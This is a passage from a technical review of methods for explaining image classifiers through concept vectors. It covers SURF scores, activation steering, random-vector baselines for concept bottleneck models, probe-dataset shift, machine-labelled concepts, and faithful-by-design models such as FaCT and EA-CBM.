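The researchers give two explanations for the poor results. Most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, but SURF also applies them to images of every other class. Most are also designed to rebuild activations or group similar ones, not to match the logits. MCD and HU-MCD add up to the logit only with their leftover term, which SURF excludes because a user can't interpret it. They have an advantage over single vectors partly because each of their five concepts can contain many directions.

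Using more concepts did not reliably improve results. CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP improved little or got worse on at least one measure, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. HU-MCD outperformed MCD only when both had few concepts, and MCD did better with more. This is less favourable to HU-MCD than its own deletion tests had suggested.

### What SURF's results depend on

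SURF treats each importance as a weight in a sum, but CRAFT's importances are shares of variance. In the example above, weights of 3 and 1 became importances of 0.9 and 0.1. The importances are also never negative, even when the weights are. CRAFT's coefficients are never negative either, so every concept in SURF's sum can only raise the rebuilt logit. The rule would then tend to call every attribute present, which may be why CRAFT scored 19.6% on the attributes, well below the 50% expected by chance. Multiplying CRAFT's importances by its coefficients will give users a wrong answer, but the CRAFT paper does not propose using them that way.

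The 2025 preprint provides evidence that the importances cause much of the problem. Kumar and colleagues kept each method's concept vectors but learned new importances to match the model's logits. CRAFT's probability error fell from 0.799 to 0.420, and ICE's from 0.977 to 0.308. Both error measures improved for every method except plain clustering. The vectors therefore contained considerably more of what the classifier uses than could be recovered with the original importances.

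A perfect SURF score is also weak evidence that an explanation is useful. In the random check, the perfect explanation gave each class a single vector taken from the classifier's own final layer. It scored perfectly because SURF's rule has the same form as that layer. Kumar and Ahuja accept that researchers need to assess interpretability separately. SURF does not check whether the concepts are named correctly either.

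SURF covers only the final layer after global average pooling, so it provides no evidence about whether concept vectors can locate concepts.

The preprint comes closer to this question. The researchers removed the pooling from a ResNet-50, so that its output could depend on where a pattern appeared, and gave each concept a set of spatial weights s that sum to 1 over the grid:

rebuilt logit = Σ_p Σ_k importance_k × (a_p · v_k) × s_k,p

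Adding learned spatial weights reduced both errors for every method tested. CRAFT's probability error fell from 0.420 to 0.203, and PCA's fell from 0.216 to 0.055. When the concept vectors were also trained to match the logits, the error was only 0.023.

This is good evidence that ignoring position makes an explanation less faithful when the classifier itself uses position. But the spatial weights only describe where the classifier generally relies on a concept for a given class, so they can't be used to locate the concept in a new picture. The researchers also note that spatial weights don't help in networks that use average pooling, as most current networks do.

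The better fit was also fragile. On small greyscale pictures of clothing, methods that kept their original concept vectors but learned importances and spatial weights matched the model's top class at most about 76% of the time, compared with almost 99% at best on Caltech-101. On a sample of 100 training images, small changes designed to fool the explanation raised the probability error from 0.038 to 0.627 for PCA, and from 0.009 to 0.388 even for the vectors trained to match the logits. An explanation can therefore reproduce the classifier's output on familiar images without following its computation on others.

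### Pushing activations along a concept vector

Activation steering adds a concept instead of deleting it. Researchers add the concept's vector to the activations and check whether the output changes as it would if the concept were in the image. They take a full-sized step along the vector, rather than the tiny step used in TCAV.

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models that take images and text and respond in text. The vector for each concept was the average difference in activations across 100 pairs of images, such as a photograph with a cat and an edited copy without it. Adding this vector at the best layer made the models mention the missing object in 59% of cases on average. The rate was 75% for emotions and about 25% for visual styles and for abstract concepts such as justice.

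They also compared steering with the effect of the real concept:

ratio = (rise in the word's logit from adding the vector) / (rise from the concept being in the image)

If a real cat raises the logit for "cat" by 5 and the vector raises it by 4.5, the ratio is 0.9. Across the six models, the ratios were 0.85 to 0.98 for objects, styles and emotions, and 0.78 to 0.88 for abstract concepts. This is some of the strongest evidence for concept vectors, since a direction with no influence on the output would have a ratio near 0.

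However, the ratio can be high even if the vector captures more than the cat. Suppose the rest of the network were linear, with weights w for the word "cat", and let d_i be the difference in activations for pair i. The vector is the average difference, v = (1/N) Σ_i d_i. Adding it to each of the N images raises the "cat" logits by a total of N(w · v) = Σ_i (w · d_i). This equals the total effect of the real cats, so the ratio would be 1 whatever the pairs differed in. If the editing software had removed the cat's cushion along with the cat, the vector would include the cushion and the ratio would still be 1. The ratio thus tests whether the network responds to the average difference roughly as a linear system would. Whether "cat" is the right name for the vector depends on how cleanly the image pairs isolate the cat.

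The ratio also compares totals, so a vector that has far too large an effect in one image and none in another can still score 1. If the researchers computed the ratio on the same pairs they used to learn the vector, as their formulas suggest, new images would be a harder test.

In one model, adding object vectors multiplied the word's unnormalised probability by up to 5.2 × 10²¹, a rise of about 50 in the logit. A real object is unlikely to have such a large effect, yet that model's ratio for objects was 0.92. The two figures may come from different layers, or a few extreme cases may dominate the average. When the researchers made the vector five times as long and added it near the end of the network, the models often failed to produce the concept. The objection about unrealistic activations also applies to steering.

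Subtracting the vector made the models mention the object much less often, as expected if naming it depends on the concept. But in deeper layers, the logit measure for the suppressed word rose sharply instead of falling. Deng and colleagues suggest that the models compensate by attending more to the image. They acknowledge that they inferred this mechanism from the models' behaviour and that it needs other evidence.

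Entangled vectors, such as a vector for "red" that points partly towards "triangle", are also a problem for steering. Deng and colleagues take their vectors from the last token of the input, which isn't tied to any image patch, so their test doesn't show whether the vectors can locate concepts. Researchers can check how much of the effect depends on the vector's direction by adding a random vector of the same length and comparing the results.

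## Random concept vectors and mismatched example images

Random vectors are a useful check on post-hoc CBMs as well as on steering. If a CBM built on random vectors is about as accurate as one built on concept vectors, then the accuracy of the second is not evidence that its scores measure the concepts they are named after.

### How a final layer can undo random scores

Suppose a layer's 512 activations vary in only two independent ways, described by the latent numbers z₁ and z₂. Every image's activations then lie on a plane in the 512-dimensional space. Let the original classifier compute the zebra logit as 5z₁ − 3z₂.

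Now take two random directions in place of concept vectors. On this plane, their scores might be

c₁ = 0.6z₁ − 0.8z₂

c₂ = z₁ + 0.5z₂

The rows of the score matrix are (0.6, −0.8) and (1, 0.5), and its determinant is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. Because the determinant isn't zero, we can invert the matrix and recover the latent numbers:

z₁ = (0.5c₁ + 0.8c₂) / 1.1

z₂ = (−c₁ + 0.6c₂) / 1.1

Putting these into the formula for the zebra logit gives 5c₁ + 2c₂, so a final layer with the weights 5 and 2 matches the original classifier on every image. For example, an image with z = (2, 1) has random scores of 0.4 and 2.5, and both models give it a logit of 7. If someone had named the two directions "striped" and "grass", the CBM's explanation would credit stripes with 2 points and grass with 5. Swapping the names would credit stripes with 5 and grass with 2, without changing any prediction.

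Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general version. Let the activations be a = Uz, where z contains m latent numbers, and let P be a matrix of K random vectors. The scores are c = PUz. If K is at least m, then with probability 1

z = (PU)⁺c

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes PU here. Nobody has to calculate it, because ordinary training can find final-layer weights that do the same job.

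The proof assumes that the activations lie exactly on a flat subspace, that only a linear step separates them from the original logits, and that any function applied to the scores is reversible. Real activations lie near such a subspace at best, and they may lie on a curved surface. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on a known result that projecting onto random directions approximately preserves distances. The number of directions needed grows linearly with the number of latent dimensions but only logarithmically with the number of activations. The final classifier may then need to be more flexible than a single linear layer to invert the mapping from activations to scores.

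Recovery that is possible in principle can also fail in practice. If the second row were (0.61, −0.79), the determinant would be only 0.014, and small errors in the scores would become large errors in z. Rounding each score to yes or no would lose much of the information.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a related result without assuming a subspace. Let d be the number of activations, k the number of random vectors, w the original weights for a class, and λ the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The average squared error of the best rebuilt logit is then at most

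λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

With 512 activations, 256 random vectors halve the bound and 512 bring it to zero. Far fewer may be enough, for the reason given in the subspace argument.

### Random vectors on real photographs

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They gave post-hoc CBMs increasing numbers of random vectors and trained only the final layer. As they added vectors, accuracy approached that of the classifier without a bottleneck. CBMs with meaningful concepts, taken from Broden, from a database of common-sense knowledge or from a language model, were only slightly more accurate than CBMs with the same number of random vectors. They found the same pattern on CUB and two other datasets. They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the activations from the scores for the random vectors. Its error fell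 as they added vectors, as expected from the argument.

Researchers still use accuracy to choose concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) compares several methods of building a concept set by measuring the accuracy of the resulting CBMs. Accuracy nearly stops improving at about 300 concepts. It follows a similar curve as random vectors are added, so comparing accuracy can show which set preserves more information, but not which has the right names.

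Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many concepts each class can use. They measure this with the number of effective concepts (NEC):

NEC = (1/C) Σ_i (number of non-zero weights for class i)

where C is the number of classes. With only a few weights per class, the final layer has less freedom to undo random scores. The table shows accuracy with an NEC of 5. VLG-CBM is the researchers' own model, which learns its concepts from the labels of an object detector.

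| Dataset and network | Random vectors | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In most rows the limit separates random vectors from learned concepts, but in the last row random vectors beat the label-free CBM by 15 percentage points. The ResNet-18 in that row had already learned to identify the bird species. Its activations probably separate the species so well that training can find a few useful directions among the 512 random vectors for each species. A low NEC is therefore not enough, and a CBM's accuracy also needs to be compared with that of random vectors on the same network.

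The limit also helps a model's top five concepts account for its decisions. Users often see only these five concepts of a CBM, so Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each class in models trained without the limit. On CUB, this changed 49% of predictions for the label-free CBM, and 81% and 98% for two other models, so the top five concepts did not account for those decisions. For VLG-CBM, trained with an NEC of 5, only 0.12% of predictions changed.

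### Correct classes from wrong concepts

Elements, the dataset of drawn shapes, lets researchers check the concepts as well as the classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues took a network trained on images with several objects and built post-hoc CBMs for a new task, sorting images of single objects into 36 classes. They then predicted the class from the concept scores, once with a trained final layer, as usual, and once with the correct rule, under which, for example, "red", "striped" and "square" together mean the class "red striped square".

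| Images and labels used to learn the vectors | Cosine similarity to reference vectors | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.57 | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images | 0.47 | 77% | 100% | 21% |
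| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 0.02 | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.05 | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 0.05 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.02 | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained layer's accuracy does not reveal any of the failures. The layer classifies perfectly even with vectors learned from visually different images, such as abstract patterns, although the correct rule gets only 21% with those vectors. With labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches for whatever a text describes, the correct rule gets 4%, barely above the 2.8% expected by chance. Those vectors still have a concept accuracy of 85%, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Each object has only one colour, one shape and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any given image, and predicting "absent"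 every time would usually be correct.

The correct rule is a strict test because a trained layer can legitimately correct for scores that are all too high or too low, while a fixed rule might not. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from badly scaled scores instead of wrong concepts. But a user who reads the scores as "red" and "striped" applies something close to the fixed rule, so a large gap between the two columns is a good reason to distrust the explanation.

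### What cosine similarity can miss

The results in the row with randomly flipped labels look contradictory. The vectors recognise the concepts 98% of the time, yet they are almost at right angles to the reference vectors, which the researchers learned from the full set of task images with true labels.

A vector can have low cosine similarity to a concept vector and still separate images with the concept from images without it if activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose that images with a concept have activations near (1, 0), images without it have activations near (−1, 0), and the second activation always stays within 0.01 of zero. The obvious concept vector is (1, 0). The vector (0.02, 1) points mostly in the second direction, where activations barely vary, and its cosine similarity to (1, 0) is only 0.02. Yet it separates the images perfectly, with scores between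 0.01 and 0.03 for those with the concept and between −0.03 and −0.01 for those without it.

The paper does not establish that this is what happened. All four rows with similarities near zero use the training procedure of a label-free CBM or VLG-CBM, while the other rows use ordinary concept vectors, so the procedure could be causing the low similarities. A label-free CBM trained on perfect labels would help settle this. Cosine similarity also doesn't indicate which of these vectors work, since the similarities in those four rows are all between 0.02 and 0.05 while concept accuracy ranges from 56 to 98%.

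A high similarity can also be misleading. Vectors learned from images in which all the objects share the concept have a similarity of 0.97 but a concept accuracy of 70%. This is probably because several striped objects produce a higher score than one does, so a cutoff suited to the probe images is too high for the task images. If so, only the cutoff is wrong, not the direction, which fits the 99% accuracy with the correct rule. Testing a vector's scores on labelled task images is a better way to find out whether it measures a concept than comparing its direction with another vector's.

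### When probe images differ from task images

Schmalwasser and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. The first is a shift between the probe images and the images the classifier works on. "Striped" may mean the same thing in a fabric sample and on a bird, but the network's activations can differ so much that a boundary learned from fabric fails on birds. The researchers adapt a known bound on the resulting error:

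J_task ≤ J_probe + ½D + Ω + λ

J_task and J_probe are the average concept errors on the task images and the probe images. D measures how different the two sets of activations are, Ω accounts for the limited number of images, and λ is the combined error of the best single predictor for both sets. λ is small if the concept means the same thing in both sets and one predictor can recognise it in both.

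To estimate D, they train a classifier to tell the activations of probe images from those of task images. If ε is its error rate, then

D ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

D ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5), to 2, when it makes no mistakes. At D = 2, ½D is 1, so the bound allows any error at all. The bound is therefore more useful as a warning than as a prediction of the error. It has the practical advantage of needing no concept labels for the task images. On Elements, the estimate of D had a correlation above 0.9 with the change in concept error between the two sets. The correlation was above 0.85 on CUB and Broden, but this is a weaker test because it uses only two datasets.

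Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, show how changing the probe images affects the explanations. They used images from ADE20k and Pascal, two parts of Broden, to explain a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. One of their methods fits a simple rule that predicts the network's answer from the concepts labelled in each image.

| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
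|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Both columns use the same network. Some differences arise because the datasets label different things, and an explanation can only include labelled concepts. Others reflect how often a concept appears in each dataset. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images, which may be why the dog concept helps "explain" a corn field.

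Explanations of single channels also changed. Of the 123 channels that the researchers labelled with both datasets, 60 received very different names, such as "pool table" from one dataset and "horse" from the other.

They also learned vectors for the same 32 concepts from each dataset. Both sets of vectors recognised their concepts well in their own dataset, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was under 0.1. Given the results on Elements, this low similarity doesn't prove that the two vectors would give different results for the same image. A more direct test would apply each vector to the other dataset's images. The changes in the explanations are stronger evidence, and they support the researchers' advice to choose probe images that resemble the network's training images. The researchers point out that few datasets have the concept labels this requires.

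### When a machine supplies the labels

Having a machine label the task images gets around the shortage and avoids the shift between datasets, but it introduces the second cause of failure, systematic labelling errors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also allow vectors made by encoding concept names with CLIP, which need no probe images.

Let c* be the true label, c̃ the machine's label and ĉ the score learned from the machine's labels. With a linear predictor and the usual penalties, training stops when the remaining errors have no average relationship with any activation a_j:

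E[(ĉ − c̃)a_j] = 0 for every j

For the result to be the best predictor of the true labels too, the same must hold with c* in place of c̃. Since ĉ − c* = (ĉ − c̃) + (c̃ − c*), and the first part already averages to zero, the condition becomes

E[(c̃ − c*)a_j] = 0 for every j

The machine can make mistakes as long as they are unrelated to the activations. For example, a machine that answers "boat" whenever it detects water might be given pictures of a boat at sea, an empty sea, a boat on a trailer and an empty street. Its error is +1 for the empty sea, −1 for the boat on the trailer and 0 for the other two. If an activation is 1 for water and 0 otherwise, the average of error times activation is 0.25, so training wrongly pushes the "boat" vector towards water.

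Random mistakes do much less harm, as the 98% for flipped labels shows, although they do not quite meet the condition. A flip always changes "present" to "absent" or the reverse, so the errors are related to the concept. With 25% of labels flipped, though, 75% of images with the concept are still labeled "present", compared with 25% of those without it. A predictor that learns these proportions is underconfident, but a cutoff of 0.5 still gives the right answers.

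Errors in the labels from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO were all significantly correlated with activations on both Elements and CUB. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling systems by their average correlation. Grounding DINO is the best of the three on Elements by this measure, with 0.142 compared with 0.152 and 0.155, but it did by far the worst with the correct rule. The correlation doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, so on its own it is a poor basis for choosing a system.

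Grounding DINO learned from natural images, so plain shapes on a white background may be unusually hard for it. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared the model's labels with human or known ones on three datasets. Precision is the share of the model's "present" labels that are right, and recall is the share of present concepts it finds.

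| Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Computer-drawn 3D shapes | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The result for birds may overstate how well the detector works. In the VLG-CBM procedure, the detector searches each image only for concepts listed for that image's class. If Debole and colleagues kept this step, the list alone could produce much of the agreement, since CUB's usual labels are the same for every photograph of a species. Their prompt for LLaVA, another labelling system, also includes the class before the question about the concept.

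Debole and colleagues also found that poor concepts often had little effect on class predictions. On the 3D shapes, a label-free CBM scored 0.96 for its class predictions, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.31 for its concepts. A CBM trained on true concept labels scored 0.99 for both.

They suggest accounting for the machine's confidence during training and asking people to label the concepts it handles badly. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) similarly refines machine-labelled CBMs with a small number of annotations. A small set of human-labelled task images would also let researchers measure concept accuracy directly.

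### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

A concept explanation suggests that the network detects the concepts and infers the class from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the concepts should then be easier to learn than the class. They trained linear classifiers on a network's activations to predict each concept and compared the results with those for the classes. Their measure, average precision adjusted for how common each label is, runs from 0 to 100%. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On CUB, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

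Individual explanations also relied on concepts that were harder to learn than the class being explained. All ten scene classes examined had at least one such concept among their most important. For example, "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five most important concepts in its explanation scored lower: toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1% and screen door 9.6%.

The researchers conclude that explanations should use only easily learned concepts, and that learnability is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be correct. Koh and colleagues similarly note that in ordinary networks, even if a combination of activations predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only the network's representation of that concept changes.

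It is less clear whether learnability is strictly necessary, because a network can combine several unreliable clues into a reliable answer. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. A concept can also score badly because it is small, rare or inconsistently labelled. But the weak scores still matter to users, because an explanation that cites a bathtub is of little use if the bathtub score is usually wrong.

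### How many concepts people can use

An explanation can include too many concepts, even if they are all correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants to mark which concepts were present in a photograph and then choose which of four classes the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Predictions guessed correctly | Median time per image |
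|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

When explanations contained more concepts, participants took longer and were worse at recognising the concepts, but they predicted the network's answer about as well. With the examples, they did nearly as well in less time. When participants could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64.

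The researchers recommend a maximum of 32 concepts. This figure depends partly on the options they offered, and the recognition task did not go beyond 32, but it is far below the 112 concepts of the usual CUB models. Besides helping users, a short list makes it harder for a trained final layer to exploit meaningless scores, so accuracy becomes somewhat better evidence for the concepts.

### Stability across samples

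Even with a suitable probe dataset, a concept vector depends on which random negative images the analyst draws. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of negative images. Experiments with up to 300 negative images confirmed this for several image networks, including a vision transformer, and for every tested method of learning the vector.

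The TCAV score can keep varying between runs even when the concept vector barely changes, because the score depends only on the signs of the slopes. If the slope for an image would be exactly zero with unlimited data, random error determines its sign however large N is. Suppose 20 of 100 zebra photographs have such slopes and their signs tend to flip together. The score can then change by 0.2 between runs. If a slope would be small but not zero, its sign will eventually stabilize, but this may take more images than the analyst has.

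The best use of a fixed supply of negative images therefore depends on the goal. For a stable vector, the researchers recommend using as many as possible in one run and taking the difference between the two groups' averages, which is also the fastest method. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend splitting the images across several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

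These experiments kept the positive images fixed, so their results don't cover the larger changes that Ramaswamy and colleagues found between datasets. A stable vector can also be wrong. If every positive image of a boat also shows water, adding negative images will only make the vector represent the mixture of the two more consistently.

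## Models built to make concept explanations faithful

In most of the tests so far, researchers looked for concept vectors in a network already trained to classify images, so the network never had to use those vectors. One proposed alternative is to build networks that compute their answers through concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) does this, but the layers that produce its concept scores remain unexplained, and the scores can depend on the wrong part of the image.

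FaCT (Parchami-Araghi et al.) addresses the unexplained layers with a classifier whose logits and concept scores each split exactly into parts. The Locality-aware CBM and EA-CBM instead train each concept to depend on the region where it appears. In the CUB audit, restricting each score to a small patch was not enough, because the patch was often in the wrong place.

### Layers that add up

FaCT is made of B-cos layers. A unit in an ordinary layer computes the dot product of its weights w and its input x. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace this with

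output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

Here ŵ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, cos is the cosine similarity, and B is a setting, typically 2. Take B = 2 and the input (3, 4), which has length 5. A unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input, so its output is 5 × 1 = 5. A unit with weights (1, 0) has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

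A unit's output cannot exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only if the unit's weights and the input point in the same direction. To respond strongly to a pattern, a unit therefore has to learn weights that resemble the pattern, which makes the weights easier to interpret.

For any one image, the cosine is just a number. In the example, the unit with weights (1, 0) gives the same output as a linear unit with weights (0.6, 0). Each layer thus acts as a matrix that depends on the image, and multiplying the matrices gives a single one for the whole network:

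output = W(x) x

Every logit is then a weighted sum of the pixel values, so each pixel contributes its value times its weight. This works only because Böhle and colleagues removed the biases, the constants that ordinary layers add. If 2 points of a logit of 9 came from biases, nobody could assign those 2 points to any pixel. The researchers found that biases improve accuracy only slightly.

Many ordinary networks also reduce to a matrix for each image, apart from their biases. But Böhle and colleagues note that those matrices are hard to interpret and do poorly in quantitative tests. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to networks that process graphs, likewise distinguishes an exact sum from a meaningful one. It argues that a B-cos sum is meaningful because a unit responds strongly only when its weights match its input.

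### Concepts inside the network

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues build FaCT by inserting an SAE between two blocks of a trained, frozen B-cos network. The SAE has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts but uses only a few, usually 16 or 32, at each grid position. The later layers receive only the activations rebuilt from those concepts, so anything the SAE misses can't affect the prediction. HU-MCD, by contrast, needs a leftover term to make its concept contributions add up to the logit.

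The SAE has no biases either, and its only other step sets some numbers to zero, which is the same as multiplying them by 0. The whole chain from pixels to logits is therefore linear for a given image. Let u_p,k be the coefficient of concept k at position p, and t_p,k the weight that the later layers give it for one class. Two sums follow:

logit = Σ_k (Σ_p t_p,k × u_p,k) = sum of the concept contributions

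concept score for k = Σ_p u_p,k = sum of the pixel contributions

In a photograph of a school bus, for example, an early-layer concept for yellow contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. The same calculation can relate concepts in two layers. In one case, an early concept for curves contributes 2.9% of a later "wheel" concept's score.

FaCT traces a concept's score back through all the earlier layers to the pixels, so its map accounts for the receptive field, unlike an enlarged grid of position scores. FaCT can also trace the concept's contribution to one class instead of its score, but the researchers saw no clear difference between the two kinds of map.

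FaCT's concept contributions add up exactly to its output, but a concept's contribution can differ from how much the output would change without that concept. In the earlier example, with weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4), the first input contributes 1.8 and the second 3.2, for an output of 5. Setting the first input to 0 reduces the dot product to 3.2 and the cosine to 0.8, so the output becomes their product, 2.56. The output falls by 2.44 rather than 1.8 because removing an input also changes the cosine that scales the weights. Measuring the effect of removing a concept still requires removing it and running the network again.

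### How FaCT performed

Adding the SAE lowered FaCT's accuracy by less than 3% on ImageNet and less than 1% on CUB. These losses are relative to the B-cos network FaCT was built from, not an ordinary network.

To test their concept contributions, the researchers deleted concepts in order of importance from 400 images in 50 ImageNet classes. They compared their ranking with rankings based on gradients and on Sobol indices. Deleting concepts in their order made the logit and the accuracy fall fastest, especially in early layers. All the rankings used the same concepts, so the comparison avoids many of the usual problems with deletion tests. The Sobol ranking was at a disadvantage, though, because the large number of concepts limited the researchers to 4 sampling designs, compared with CRAFT's 32. Even those 4 took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

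They also measured whether each concept responds to similar things across images. For each image, they average the features computed by DINOv2, weighted by the concept's map. If E(I) is this average for image I, then

consistency = weighted average of cos(E(I), E(J)) over pairs of different images

Images where the concept is stronger get more weight. The researchers then subtract the consistency of a random concept, whose maps are random. Without this correction, methods that learn separate concepts for each class would have an unfair advantage, because random maps score about 0.40 within one class but almost 0 across all classes.

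On a ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 for consistency, compared with 0.09 for the single channels of the B-cos network. FaCT also scored higher than CRAFT, but CRAFT's maps were enlarged grids from a different network, so FaCT's sharper maps may explain part of the difference. In FaCT's user study, all 38 participants' ratings of late-layer concepts correlated positively with the consistency score, and for 20 of them the correlation was above 0.7. The score doesn't measure whether a concept's name is accurate, so a concept called "red wing" that always responded to red heads could score very well.

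In the user study, participants looked at the ten images in which a concept was strongest and rated how interpretable the concept was from 1 to 5. They rated FaCT's concepts much higher than single channels. One group saw each FaCT concept with its maps and another saw it without them. For early-layer concepts rated 2.5 or lower without maps, ratings were about 0.5 higher on average with maps. The rating for a concept that responded to upward-facing curves was 2.5 higher.

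The average gain may be an overestimate. Each version of a concept had only about four raters, so some concepts probably got low ratings by chance. Those ratings would tend to rise with a new group of people even if the maps made no difference.

### Concepts in every explanation

In early layers, deleting just a few concepts made FaCT's accuracy collapse. The researchers traced this to a small set of concepts active in every image and contributing to every decision. They suspect these concepts represent the average activations, which the SAE needs to reconstruct any image. An SAE with biases could store that average in them, but FaCT omits biases so that the concepts' contributions add up to the whole output. If so, the explanation includes a constant part of the computation as a set of concepts.

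An explanation of why the network chose "school bus" will therefore include concepts that also contribute to the answer for a photograph of a fox. The sum is correct, but these concepts help little in explaining the choice of "school bus". When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, the sudden collapse disappeared, and their ranking still did better than the others.

Comparing two classes can make such a list easier to read, because anything that contributes equally to both logits cancels out. FaCT's classes share one set of concepts, so this comparison is easy. In a basketball photograph that the network labelled "volleyball", concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits, while other concepts contributed to only one. CRAFT learns separate concepts for each class, so it listed what looks like the same floor once for basketball and once for volleyball,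 without linking them.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues accept that a faithful sum doesn't guarantee interpretable concepts. Participants gave some of FaCT's concepts low ratings, and the researchers don't know whether a network without such concepts could be as accurate. The set of concepts also depends on the SAE's settings. When the researchers changed how many concepts could be active at once, the learned directions had a stability score of 0.70 to 0.76, where identical sets would score 1. Two versions of FaCT can therefore explain the same photograph with different sums, even though each sum is exact for its own version.

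### Training concepts on the right region

The model in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* learns where concepts belong without human labels. A language model first lists concepts that combine an attribute with a part, such as "black beak". CLIP then processes each photograph one patch at a time and compares each patch with the concept names, so a bird's head can't raise the score of a patch that shows only the tail.

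The researchers use these comparisons to guide the learning of one prototype per concept, a vector meant to represent how the concept typically looks. They compare each prototype with the activations at every grid position to produce a target map, then train the classifier so that each concept's own map resembles its target.

On CUB, the brightest region contained the marked body part 72% of the time, compared with 65% for a label-free CBM and 54% for VLG-CBM. The gap was much larger on photographs of cars, at 72% compared with 38% and 21%. Part of the gain on CUB may come from larger bright regions. They covered 51% of the box around the part, compared with 38% for the label-free CBM, but the IoU was only slightly higher (29.7% compared with 28.3%), so much of the extra area was probably outside the box.

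The researchers then blacked out the box around each concept. On CUB, the new model kept 79% of its concept score, compared with 87% and 90% for the two older models. On images of skin disease, it kept 66%, compared with 81% and 89%. The new model's score fell further, which is an improvement, but most of it remained even with the concept hidden. The test also had no control region, so the new model may just react more to black rectangles.

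CLIP's errors also carry over to the target maps, as the researchers acknowledge. Yan and colleagues avoid this by training EA-CBM on regions that people marked or, for computer-drawn birds, that were generated with the image. Their main version applies a concept vector at each patch token of a CLIP transformer to produce an "evidence map". The concept score is the average of this map, so training the map also changes the score the classifier receives.

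They add three penalties to the usual training for concepts and classes:

- **Matching** compares the average activations inside a marked region with all the concept vectors. The region's own concept should be the closest, so a wing should match "wing" better than "tail".
- **Grounding** favours positive values inside the region and negative ones outside. It averages the two areas separately, so a bird's eye counts as much as the rest of the picture.
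- **Perturbation** compares edited copies of the photograph. Hiding the wing should lower the "wing" score more than hiding a control region of similar size, and hiding the control should change the score very little.

The researchers compared EA-CBM with twelve other CBMs on six datasets, using Huang and colleagues' test with the 90-pixel box. For datasets that mark regions instead of points, the box only has to touch the region. EA-CBM beat the best of the other models by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points. The largest gap was on CUB, where it scored 98.4% and the next best model scored 56.2%. When 5% of the training images had concept labels and regions, which is 200 photographs on CUB, EA-CBM still scored 85.5%.

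For regions that fill less than 1% of the image, EA-CBM's hit rate was 83.8%, while the three models it was compared with scored between 38.8% and 52.1%. The test is lenient for such small regions. For a 20-by-20-pixel region away from the border of an image 224 pixels wide, a random point passes about 24% of the time. EA-CBM's result is far above that, but some of the peaks counted as hits may have been outside the region.

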